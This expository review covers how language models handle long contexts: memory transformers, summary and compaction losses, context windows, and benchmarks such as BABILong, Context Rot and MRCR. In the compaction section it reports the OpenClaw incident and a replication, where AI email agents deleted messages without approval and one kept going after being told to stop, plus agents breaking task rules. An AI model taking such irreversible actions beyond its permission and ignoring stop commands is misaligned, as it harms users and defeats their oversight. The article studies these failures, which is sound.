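| Model | Vectors carried forward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 39.1 |
| Recurrent Memory Transformer | 1 | 28.7 |
| Transformer-XL | 160 | 29.0 |
| Recurrent Memory Transformer | 10 | 26.4 |
| Transformer-XL | 800 | 26.5 |
| Transformer-XL | 1,600 | 25.7 |

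A single trained memory vector did slightly better than 160 stored ones. Increasing the memory from 5 vectors to 50 made little further difference, probably because a rough record of the topic and the last few words is enough to improve most next-word predictions.

Copying a sequence exactly is harder, because every token matters. With 60 memory vectors and segments of 120 tokens, the model's accuracy began to fall when sequences exceeded 720 tokens. Transformer-XL failed on much shorter sequences with the same memory setting.

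A fixed-size memory must eventually lose details as more segments share it. Ten vectors of 768 numbers hold 7,680 numbers, an average of 1,920 per segment after four segments. After 2,000 segments of 500 tokens each, or a million tokens, the average is less than four. The model can reserve more room for an important segment only by leaving less for the others. *RecMem* (2026), which applies this kind of memory to product recommendations, states formally that the number of memory values stays the same however many segments the model processes.

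Adding this memory to existing models can still help with documents of moderate length. Bulatov and colleagues gave RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, ten memory vectors and trained it to identify politically extreme news. Its F1 rose from 94.9 with one segment to 98.1 with four, or about 2,000 tokens. They tested it on the same 65 articles that Dai and colleagues warned against relying on, so the gain may amount to only two more articles classified correctly.

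### Memory tests with millions of tokens

Researchers have since tested memory models on BABILong texts far longer than those in the truncation tests described earlier. *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (2024) describes Recurrent Memory Transformers that trained on about 16,000 tokens and lost little accuracy at 128,000. At up to 10 million tokens, they still did better than larger models with retrieval. *BABILong* (2024) reports that during one of these tests, the memory vectors barely changed while the model processed irrelevant text, changed visibly when a fact appeared, and then kept that pattern until the question.

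*Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer* (Rodkin, Kuratov and colleagues, 2024) gave every layer a table-like memory that links keys to values. When new information arrives for a key, the model retrieves the old value, removes it and writes the new one. For example, if Mary moves from the kitchen to the garden, the model can replace her location without changing John's. After training on 50 key-value pairs, the model remained accurate through 500 updates. On BABILong questions that depend on one fact, it scored 79.9% on texts of 50 million tokens, although it had trained on texts of only 16,000.

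This is an impressive length, but the model has to remember very little. If four people can each be in one of six places, there are 6⁴ = 1,296 possible combinations, so 11 bits are enough to record where everyone is. The model also learns from training which kinds of sentence matter. By contrast, an unfamiliar contract may contain 80 obligations, each with its own conditions, and the next question could be about any of them. BABILong therefore shows that a model with a small memory can ignore millions of irrelevant tokens, but not that it can store a detailed document.

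Rodkin and colleagues used models with only 137 million parameters and left open whether the method would work as well in large ones. *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) says that Transformer-XL and the Recurrent Memory Transformer are limited by their memory, as older recurrent networks were. Because memory size matters so much, *Towards Compressive and Scalable Recurrent Memory* (2026) gives competing designs the same amount of memory before comparing them on documents of 32,768 tokens.

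### What current models use

Large models now often combine a fixed-size memory with ordinary self-attention. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, examined 11 leading open-weight models as of September 2026. Five have layers that compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size:

| Model | Layers with fixed-size memory | Layers that can look up earlier tokens |
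|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 3 of every 4 | 1 of every 4 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 3 of every 4 | 1 of every 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 3 of every 4 | 1 of every 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 of every 4 | 1 of every 4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 of 45 | 11 of 45 |

In the Qwen models, most of these layers use Gated DeltaNet, which corrects stored associations much as Rodkin's model does. Gated DeltaNet updates its memory at every token, so the text doesn't have to be split into segments. Only a quarter of the layers need a key-value cache that grows with the text.

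All 11 models keep some way to look up individual earlier tokens. Tan and colleagues explain that a fixed-size memory compresses text before a later question arrives, and that the model generally can't recover details lost in compression. A layer that can look up tokens avoids this problem as long as the document fits in the window. The survey can't show how closed models such as Claude and GPT-6 work, because their developers don't publish these details.

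The key-value cache also reuses results from earlier tokens, which was Transformer-XL's central idea. None of the 11 models is listed as using the Recurrent Memory Transformer's special memory vectors. Overlap remains common in software built around smaller encoders and in search systems, where developers can add it without changing the model.

Some recent systems pass a memory from segment to segment as written text, which works with an ordinary language model. In *MemDuet* (2026), the model has the user's question from the start, and after each segment it replaces its notes with a new version of limited length. The question helps it choose what to keep, but it can still lose a detail whose importance becomes clear only in a later segment. *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents* (2026) traces this approach back to the earlier memory transformers and points out that most such systems keep all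 their notes in a single block of text.

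## What is lost when summaries replace the original text?

A model that rewrites its notes after every segment is writing a kind of summary. Many products then discard the original text, so the model can answer later questions only from the summary.

### Merged and running summaries

Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, compared two ways of summarising a book that exceeds the context window:

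- **Merged summaries.** The model summarises each segment separately. The software joins neighbouring summaries and the model condenses them, until only one summary remains.
- **Running summary.** The model summarises the first segment, rewrites that summary to include the second, and continues to the end of the book. If the summary gets too long, the model compresses it.

With merging, the model summarises a late chapter without any information from earlier ones. A running summary provides that information, but the model rewrites the early material many times. The average book in the study had 190,000 tokens, or 47 segments of 4,096 tokens. In a running summary, a detail from the first segment goes through 47 rounds of writing. If the software merges five summaries at a time, every detail goes through only four.

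GPT-4 summarised 100 recent books both ways. Four annotators, who worked without the books, marked everything in the summaries that confused them. They found 840 problems in the running summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The table shows the number of problems per 100 sentences.

| Problem | Running | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained person, object or place | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Event with key details missing | 4.3 | 2.3 |
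| Missing reason or motive | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Sudden jump in time or perspective | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Repetition | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Irrelevant detail | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Contradiction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language error | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Most of the problems were omissions. One summary, for example, mentioned "a mysterious man" without explaining who he was. The annotators could notice a gap like this, but not a character missing entirely, so these figures understate the loss.

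The annotators found the running summary more detailed in 83% of comparisons and the merged one in 11%. Overall, they preferred the merged summary, 54% to 44%.

Longer segments made running summaries more coherent. When Claude 2 processed 88,000 tokens at a time instead of 2,048, the share of sentences that GPT-4 judged free of problems rose from 78.6% to 90.9%. For merged summaries, the share stayed at about 91%. But a coherent summary can still be incomplete. With the longer segments, Claude 2 left the entire first generation out of its summary of a novel about several generations of a family.

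Only someone who knows the book can find such omissions reliably. For *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), five models wrote merged summaries of 26 new books, and people who had already read the books checked 3,158 of the summaries' claims. They rated 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful to the book, compared with 69% for the weakest model, Mixtral. They reported important omissions in 52% of Claude's summaries and up to 85% of other models'. Between 33% and 62% of summaries, depending on the model, had errors in the order of events.

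Claude 3 Opus worked with segments of 180,000 tokens, and the average book had 121,000, so most of its summaries needed no merging. Many of the omissions must therefore come from condensing a novel into about 600 tokens.

More recent research found a smaller difference between the two methods. *BookAsSumQA* (Miyazato, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model could answer questions about 30 books from 300-token summaries. With GPT-4o mini, merged summaries scored 22.5 and running summaries 21.9 on a measure of shared words. Scores for merged summaries fell from 25.7 for books under 20,000 words to 20.5 for books over 200,000, and scores for running summaries fell from 24.8 to 19.9. The questions covered only important relationships in each book, so the test shows little about how well the summaries preserve minor details.

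Merging summaries can also turn one mistake into several, because the model receives the earlier summaries without the original text. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, supplied relevant passages from the original at each merge, which improved summaries of novels and court cases on nearly every measure. The method that most often scored best used both the earlier summaries and selected sentences from the source.

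### Why the important detail goes missing

A model usually has to write a summary before anyone knows which details will matter. A summary of the supply contract described earlier might keep the 30-day payment period but leave out the exception for chilled goods. That summary could be good enough for other questions, but anyone who used it to check when to pay for a delivery of milk would get the wrong answer.

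*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) expresses the problem with a result from information theory:

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

A summary can make the answer to a later question easier to find, but it can't contain more information about that answer than the original text did. The paper lists exact values, units, negations and rejected options among the details a summary may lose, because they rarely seem important when the model writes it.

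Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, using 300 short paragraphs with several questions each. Two models summarised every paragraph in about a quarter of its tokens, once when given the first question and once as a general summary. The table shows accuracy on the remaining questions, in percentage points above or below the accuracy after deleting sentences at random.

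| Type of summary | Qwen3.8 Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| For the first question | −2.9 | +0.9 |
| General | +7.6 | +10.9 |

Summaries written for the first question gave about 89% accuracy on that question, the same as the full paragraph. On later questions, they were no better than random deletion (the 0.9-point gain is within the margin of error). A developer who tested only the first question would not see that the summaries had lost information needed for the later ones.

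Selecting text for the current question works better when later questions need the same information. In records of customer-service agents, keeping the passages relevant to the next step raised accuracy on later steps by about 22 points compared with random deletion, probably because later steps often needed the same order and product numbers.

Summaries also tend to keep a conclusion and drop the reasoning behind it, as *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) points out. If a summary gives a project's total cost as €4,200 without the individual items, the model can't correct the total when the user later says one price was wrong.

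### How losses add up

If a detail survives each round of summarising with probability p, and the rounds are independent, it survives n rounds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, a detail has about a 60% chance of surviving ten rounds.

In a running summary of the 47-segment book, a detail from the first segment would have a 9% chance of surviving, and one from the last segment would have a 95% chance. With four rounds of merging, every detail would have an 81% chance. Yet Chang and colleagues' annotators found running summaries more detailed, so p can't be the same for both methods. Merging several summaries into one probably discards more per round than updating a single summary.

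Real rounds are also rarely independent. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, placed 20 project decisions in a long simulated conversation, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. They then had a model summarise the conversation repeatedly as work continued:

| Rounds | Total compression | Decisions kept | Expected if every round kept 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
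| 1 | 9× | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 17× | 62% | 83% |
| 3 | 31× | 46% | 75% |

The first round of summarizing could probably remove mostly filler. Each later round roughly doubled the compression, but little filler remained, so the model had to drop decisions. Errors can also build up, because each new summary is based on the previous one.

Losses can slow down over repeated rounds of summarizing if some details are much more likely to survive than others. Suppose that half of the details always survive and the other half each have a 0.9 probability of surviving each round. On average, 95% of the details remain after one round and 67% after ten, whereas losing 5% of the remaining details every round would leave 60% after ten. The model can also recover a lost detail by reading it again in a file.

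### When an agent runs out of room

An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search. The result of each step takes up space in the context window, so the window can eventually fill up even if the user's request was only one line long.

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, August 2026) gave nine models 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific research service. Three language models judged whether each result would satisfy the user without follow-up. The table counts a run as successful if at least two of the three judged that its result would.

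| How the run ended | Runs | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Normal stop | 1,354 | 47.4% |
| Context limit | 224 | 0% |
| Error | 14 | 0% |
| During tool use | 10 | 0% |

The advertised window size did not predict how often a model's runs would end early for lack of room. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 both had windows of 1,048,576 tokens, but none of Gemini's runs ended early, compared with 52.8% of Muse Spark's. Gemma 4 31B had the smallest window, at 262,144 tokens, and 7.9% of its runs ended early, compared with 11.2% for Grok 4.5, which had a window of 500,000 tokens.

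The models filled their windows at different speeds. An agent that adds 5,000 tokens per step can take about 200 steps in a million-token window, but one that adds 50,000 can take only 20. Muse Spark often wasted space on tool calls that achieved little, and 26% of its tool calls failed. The judges noted this wasted space in 30.5% of their assessments of its runs, compared with 5.1% across all models.

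An agent that is already stuck can fill its window with failed attempts, so the context limit did not necessarily cause every failure. Two of the three lowest-ranked models also accounted for about four-fifths of the runs that ended early. Brueckner and colleagues recommend saving intermediate results so that a run that ends early doesn't lose everything.

### Compaction

Most agent software tries to avoid the limit through compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a conversation or agent run with a summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual process:

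1. When the history takes up about 90–95% of the window, the software asks the model to summarise the work so far.
2. The software starts a new context with the developer's standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.
3. When the window fills again, the model summarises the old summary together with the newer work.

Compaction is a running summary of the agent's work. Anthropic recommends it as the main way to manage long conversations and agent runs on its platform.

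Dropping the oldest messages removes text by position and leaves recent messages unchanged. Compaction can keep an old instruction that the model identifies as relevant. But it can also reword or omit something the user wrote a minute ago, and the summary may still read like a complete account of the task.

*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that four models wrote summaries of about the same length however much text they received. As an agent's history grows, each part of it therefore gets less space in the summary.

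### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with access to her email. In posts quoted by Willison (2026), Yue said she had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. By her account, the agent then "lost my original instruction" and began deleting email. A screenshot shows it continuing after she wrote "Stop don't do anything". Yue said she had to run to her computer to stop it.

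The public record supports the outline of this account but does not establish the cause. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that there are no public session logs, full prompt or investigation by OpenClaw's developers. It isn't clear where the instruction disappeared or whether another one overrode it. Yue also reportedly said she had encouraged the agent to be proactive. A lost instruction would not by itself explain why the agent ignored new messages telling it to stop.

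Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an agent based on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message asked it to continue but did not approve any deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions.

| After compaction | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
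|---|---|---|
| Summary kept the instruction | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Summary lost the instruction | 75 | 28 (37%) |

The experiment shows that compaction can cause this kind of failure, but not that compaction caused it in Yue's case. When the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Some summaries had changed the task. In one session, a request for suggestions had become a plan to delete promotional emails and spam.

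### Which instructions survive

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 instructions in conversations and agent runs of about 100,000 tokens. The compaction methods kept only 17% of them on average. Several factors affected the result:

- **Length.** In one set of agent runs, the best method kept about 90% of instructions when the history had 10,000 tokens, but far fewer at 100,000.
- **Position.** Models usually kept more of the instructions that came near the end.
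- **Wording.** Calling an instruction important raised its survival rate from 9% to 22% with one model and summary prompt.
- **Repetition.** Repeating an instruction helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

The researchers built the chat and tool-use histories by joining separate conversations on similar topics, which may have made early instructions look out of date. But the methods also kept at most 28.6% of 126 instructions that were already part of real programming tasks.

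Salle and colleagues got a much better result from 44 real coding sessions, in which compaction kept 81% of 269 user instructions, or about 75% when a different model judged them. These sessions came from Claude Code and involved different models, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

Compaction dropped 6% of instructions about which features to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but those files may not show that the user wanted to approve every change or keep one folder untouched.

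In a separate experiment, agents had to rebuild existing programs without copying the originals, going online or basing their work on the original code. The table shows the average number of these three rules missing from the summary across three models.

| Compaction | Rules missing |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |
| 30th | 2.65 |

The first summary kept 69% of the rules, and 36% remained after the tenth. If every round had kept 69%, only 3% would have remained. Differences between models partly explain this gap. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 rules, while Claude Opus 4.6's omitted only 0.51. Rules were lost even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Some agents broke the rules, but they started before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why they began.

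Standard tests can miss this kind of loss. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting after 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made no clear difference to task scores, because the agents could reread their files. But on a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or later.

A missing rule is also harder to notice than a missing fact. Zahn and Chana compressed 2,000 drug measurements to about a thirty-seventh of their length and asked a model about 20 of them. It answered 40% correctly and replied that it lacked the information for the rest. Asking about a measurement reveals that it is missing, but an agent that has lost a rule may never be asked about it.

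### Keeping instructions outside the summary

The most direct remedy is to store instructions separately and add them back after every compaction. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any lasting instructions into a list, which the software then attached to the summary. The table shows the results for three types of history.

| History | Instructions kept: summary | Instructions kept: list | Compliance: summary only | Compliance: with list |
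|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs with tools | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Long research tasks | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

In the compliance test, a model chose between two responses, only one of which followed the instruction. With the summary alone, it did little better than chance. Asking the summariser to preserve instructions helped less than keeping a separate list of them, and summaries of the chat histories still kept under 40% of the instructions. The separate list has to be updated when a user changes or withdraws an instruction.

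Facts can also stay outside the summary. *ConCise* (2026) describes adding each new conclusion to a list without rewriting earlier ones. This avoids losing information with each rewrite, but the list grows every round. Zahn and Chana stored their drug measurements in a database and answered every test question correctly. Their facts were much easier to store than the conditions of a contract because they had a uniform format and a unique key for each value.

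Keeping a full copy of the history prevents permanent loss, but the agent still has to find the right passage. Salle and colleagues saved the history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where the file was. This did not improve scores on the paper-reproduction test, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. In Yao and colleagues' customer-service test, a system that could fetch deleted text reached 69.1% accuracy, compared with 88.8% for the full history, and used slightly more tokens.

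For actions that are hard to undo, software can enforce the rule itself. If an email tool requires the user to click a confirmation button before it deletes anything, that requirement still applies after compaction, whatever the summary contains.

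## Do longer context windows solve the problem?

A long enough window solves the problem of missing text by letting the model receive the whole document. The supply contract described earlier takes up less than half a percent of a million-token window, so the payment rule and its exception are in the same input and self-attention can connect them. The model may still fail to use both clauses, and in tests from 2025 and 2026, how well models used long inputs varied widely by task.

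### How windows grew

One way to afford a longer window is sparse attention, which skips most pairs of tokens. Longformer, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2020, lets each token draw on the 256 tokens on either side of it. A few global tokens connect with the whole document. In terms of the attention mask M described earlier:

M(i, j) = 0 if |i − j| ≤ 256, or if token i or token j is global

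M(i, j) = −∞ otherwise

For 4,096 tokens, local attention covers about 4,096 × 512 = 2,097,152 pairs, the same number as in eight separate segments of 512 tokens. Each global token adds only about 8,000 pairs, so Longformer needs about as much computation as splitting, but it has no fixed boundaries. Doubling the document's length doubles the number of pairs instead of quadrupling it.

The drawback is that most distant tokens connect only indirectly. The exception in the contract is more than 2,000 tokens from the payment rule, so information needs at least eight layers to travel between them through overlapping neighbourhoods. A global token can pass it on in two layers, but only in a single vector that also has to carry information for the rest of the document. For question answering, Longformer makes every question token global, so each one can attend directly to both clauses.

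Many later models combine local and full attention. Google's Gemma 3, for example, has one full-attention layer for every five layers with a local window of 1,024 tokens.

Position encodings had to change too. With rotary encoding, a model trained on 4,096 tokens meets unfamiliar angles at greater distances. The simplest repair divides every position by a constant s:

m′ = m / s

With s = 2, token 8,192 gets the position 4,096, and the slowest pair of numbers turns by at most 27 degrees, as it did in training. But the fastest pair turns by only half a radian (about 29 degrees) per token. Stretching the same model to 1,048,576 tokens would take s = 256, and neighbouring tokens would then differ by only about 0.2 degrees in the fastest pair, which makes word order hard to detect. YaRN, a method from 2023, rescales only the slow pairs, because the fast ones went through every angle many times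 in training.

Developers usually follow rescaling with more training on long texts, but rescaling still has limits. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), a model trained on sequences of 73,728 tokens and extended with YaRN scored zero on every retrieval sample longer than two million tokens. The long samples also contained eight similar requests instead of the two in training, so length may not be the only cause.

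At 131,072 tokens, the table of scores for one attention head has 17 billion entries and would take up about 34 gigabytes. FlashAttention, a faster implementation of attention that Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, avoids storing the full table by calculating the scores in small blocks and keeping running totals for the softmax. The result is the same as with ordinary attention. Memory use grows only in proportion to the length of the text, although the amount of arithmetic still grows with the square of the length.

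### What fits now, and what does not

A million-token window can hold nearly any single document that people work with. The hospital records and court cases on which truncation greatly reduced accuracy are under 3,000 tokens long on average. The books in Chang and colleagues' study of summaries average 190,000 tokens, so a current model can read most of them without splitting. A model that reads such documents whole can avoid all five losses in the contract example.

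Some documents are still too long, such as the longest in He and colleagues' benchmark, which have about two million tokens. Collections and large code bases exceed the window by far more. The Linux kernel had about 40 million lines of code in early 2025. At ten tokens per line, that is 400 million tokens, enough to fill a one-million-token window 400 times. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) builds a test from the citation links between scientific papers in the Semantic Scholar database, but it uses only small samples because the full citation network is far too large for any model.

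An agent can work on text longer than its context window by opening files piece by piece, but it rarely reads everything. One agent in *Language Model Harnesses* could read at most 6 kilobytes of a file at a time and make about a thousand model calls per run. A text of four million tokens takes up about 16 megabytes, or some 2,600 such pieces. The agent therefore has to search for promising passages, so it can miss evidence for the same reasons as a retrieval system.

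### Two silent failures with the same symptom

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) includes a question about one of its chat histories, which are about 113,000 tokens long. The user had mentioned the dates of a gardening workshop and of planting some tomato saplings, and asked how many days had passed between them. The correct answer was six, or seven counting the last day. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't contain the dates.

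Both dates were in the model's input. If the chat software had dropped the two messages, the model would have had good reason to give the same reply, and the user would have seen no difference. These are two separate failures:

| | Text never reached the model | Text reached the model but was not used |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault lies | The software around the model | The model |
| Effect of a larger window | Repairs it, if the text then fits | None |
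| Effect of a more capable model with the same input | None | Often repairs it |
| Effect of removing irrelevant text | Helps if it makes room for the evidence | Often helps |

With a larger window, a developer can stop truncating and pass in the whole document. The model then receives the evidence that truncation removed, but also a lot of irrelevant text, which can make that evidence harder to use.

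Researchers distinguish a model's context window from its effective context length, the input length up to which it performs a given task well. The effective length depends on the task and the score required. RULER, a set of tests that Nvidia researchers published in 2024, used a threshold of 85.6%, Llama 2 7B's score on texts of 4,000 tokens. Only about half of the models they tested reached that score at 32,000 tokens, although all advertised windows at least that long.

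### Lost in the Middle

The best-known early result on how the position of information affects accuracy comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023). Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied where that passage appeared. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the right passage came first and 53.8% when it was in the middle, which was lower than the 56.1% it scored with no passages.

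The effect is weaker in later models, at least for simple searches. In 2025, Chroma placed a fact at 11 positions in long texts and found that the position made no notable difference. By then, other researchers had moved from studying the position of the evidence to studying the length of the input.

### Does length alone do harm?

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a model's ability to find evidence from its ability to use it. They took short problems that models usually solve, split each into evidence and a question, and inserted irrelevant text between the two. At first, this text came from essays by the investor Paul Graham. The evidence stayed in one piece at the start, where models find it most easily.

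The researchers gave the models four kinds of problem: adding up three of 50 listed numbers, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (MMLU) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). In separate runs, they asked the models to recite the evidence and the question, and counted only exact matches as correct.

Llama 3.1 8B has a window of 128,000 tokens. When padding brought 1,000 multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens each, the model recited 970 of them perfectly, as well as it recited the unpadded problems. But its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Much of the loss in accuracy occurred at far shorter lengths. At about 7,000 tokens, the model's accuracy at adding three numbers dropped by 59 points from 96%, while its recitation score dropped by 8 points.

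The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy fell less, but Llama still lost 7 points on school mathematics and 48 on adding numbers at 30,000 tokens. They then masked the padding so that the model gave it no attention. The model now used the same words as in the short version, and only the distance between evidence and question differed. The table shows accuracy in percent.

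| Task | Llama, no padding | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no padding | Mistral 7B, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

The distance between the evidence and the question doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy either. In another test, the researchers put the blank spaces first and the evidence directly before the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

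"Length alone" is a slightly misleading name for these results. The masking test removed the extra text from the model's attention but kept the distance between the evidence and the question. The test with the evidence next to the question still included the blank tokens. No test removed both the distance and the extra tokens, and with rotary encoding there would be little left to measure, because attention scores depend only on the distances between tokens. The experiments show that either distance or extra tokens can do harm when the evidence is easy to find. Du and colleagues point to earlier work that traces the problem with distance to training, in which some distances are much more common than others.

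They also tested three commercial models, using only the blank spaces. The table shows the change in percentage points when 30,000 blank tokens separate the evidence from the question.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 0.0 | −4.8 | 0.0 |
| School mathematics | −7.0 | −6.0 | +6.2 |
| Multiple choice | −1.0 | −67.6 | −3.9 |
| Programming | −3.1 | −4.8 | −1.8 |

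Most of these losses are small, and Gemini improved at mathematics. The one huge drop was Claude's, from 82.2% to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Claude probably often gave no valid answer, which is a different problem from reasoning badly. Its results for adding numbers and for programming are identical at every length, so one row may be a copying error. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation test on commercial models, partly because these sometimes refused to recite a long input, so the study doesn't establish that those models had found the evidence.

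To shorten the input, the software first asks the model to recite the relevant evidence, then starts a new prompt that contains only this evidence and the question. On school mathematics problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Accuracy also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% with no padding, so a small part of the gain is unrelated to length. GPT-4o, which was already good at finding evidence, gained up to 4 points on one set of RULER questions and up to 2.6 on another.

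Reciting the evidence before answering works only if the recitation is complete. Du and colleagues left out RULER results for the open-weight models because errors in finding the evidence made the method perform worse than answering directly. If a model recites the contract's payment rule but not the exception, the omission has much the same effect as truncating the contract.

### Context Rot

Chroma's study came out three months earlier and tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma sells a database for retrieval systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs are unreliable. It published its code, so others can check the results.

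Most of the experiments used a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model must find one fact in a long text about something else. Models do very well on the standard version, where the question and the fact share most of their words. When Chroma made the wording less similar, accuracy fell faster as the text got longer. The models could answer the same questions in short texts, so the wording alone wasn't too hard for them.

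Wrong statements that resembled the correct answer also reduced accuracy more in longer texts. One question asked for the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate. The correct answer was to write every week, but elsewhere in the text a college professor recommended writing every day. A single statement like this lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer, while Claude models more often responded that they couldn't find the answer.

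This matters for contracts and reports because they are full of near-matches, such as last year's revenue or the payment terms for another class of goods. A test that hides an odd sentence about pizza in a collection of essays would not reveal the problem.

All 18 models found the fact more easily when Chroma shuffled the surrounding sentences into random order. The researchers had expected a stray fact to stand out more in a well-ordered essay, and they don't know why the opposite happened.

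In the chat-history test, every model did better with about 300 tokens of relevant messages than with the full 113,000 tokens. Letting the models reason before answering raised scores in both conditions but did not close the gap between them. Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they often declined to answer, as in the gardening example.

Chroma also asked models to copy a text made of one word repeated up to 10,000 times, with a single different word among the repeats. Every model became less accurate as the text got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes began to produce unrelated text after 500 to 750 words. Because the output is as long as the input, the test measures how well a model writes long texts as much as how well it reads them.

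Together, the two studies showed that surrounding text could make models from 2024 and 2025 answer worse, even when the evidence they needed was in the context window. The size of the loss varied too much between tasks and models to establish a length at which it starts. Anthropic has since adopted the term "context rot" in its documentation, where it warns developers that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows.

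### Finding a passage in 2026

The best models have become much better at retrieval. The table shows scores on the version of MRCR v2 with eight similar requests, at about a million tokens. The scores come from AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, the software vendor CodingFleet and, for GPT-6 Astra, Willison, who describes what appears to be the same test.

| Model | Score |
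|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

GPT-6 Astra's score is for inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. It scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. OpenAI has already replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra. The other figures are second-hand, and the sites don't fully agree. CodingFleet, for example, gives Opus 4.6 a score of 76%. But the differences between sites are much smaller than the differences between models with the same advertised window. Newer models aren't always better, since Opus 4.7 scored lower than Opus 4.6.

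MRCR v2 is a fair test of one of Chroma's main findings because the model has to pick the right reply from several near-matches. GPT-6 Astra has almost no difficulty doing this at lengths where models failed most of the time a year earlier.

### Following links and counting

GraphWalks, the test with a long list of connections between points, is harder. Some questions require finding the direct "parents" of a point, the points that link to it, while others require searching outwards over several steps. In the table, the F1 scores for GPT-5.5 come from CodingFleet, and those for the other two models come from Agentpedia, which quotes Anthropic's results.

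| Model | Search, 256,000 tokens | Search, 1 million tokens | Parents, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | | 45.4 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 83.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 97.5 |

If 85 counts as a good score on GraphWalks, Mythos 5 has an effective context length of at least a million tokens for finding parents, but between 256,000 and a million for searches. But as Chroma points out, a longer GraphWalks input also contains a larger network, so some of the decline comes from the harder problem rather than the length.

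In October 2026, Tran and Saparov separated the effect of text length from the effect of the number of reasoning steps. Their test gives a model descriptions of scientific papers with their reference lists, mixed with unrelated text. The model must work out whether a chain of citations connects one paper to another, which of several papers a chain leads to, or how many papers such chains can reach. They could change the amount of unrelated text without changing the citation network, and the length of the chain without changing the amount of text.

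Adding more text did not change either model's score by a statistically significant amount. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% at 200,000 tokens and 60% at 922,000, and GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. However, with at most 100 examples per setting, the test could have missed a moderate decline.

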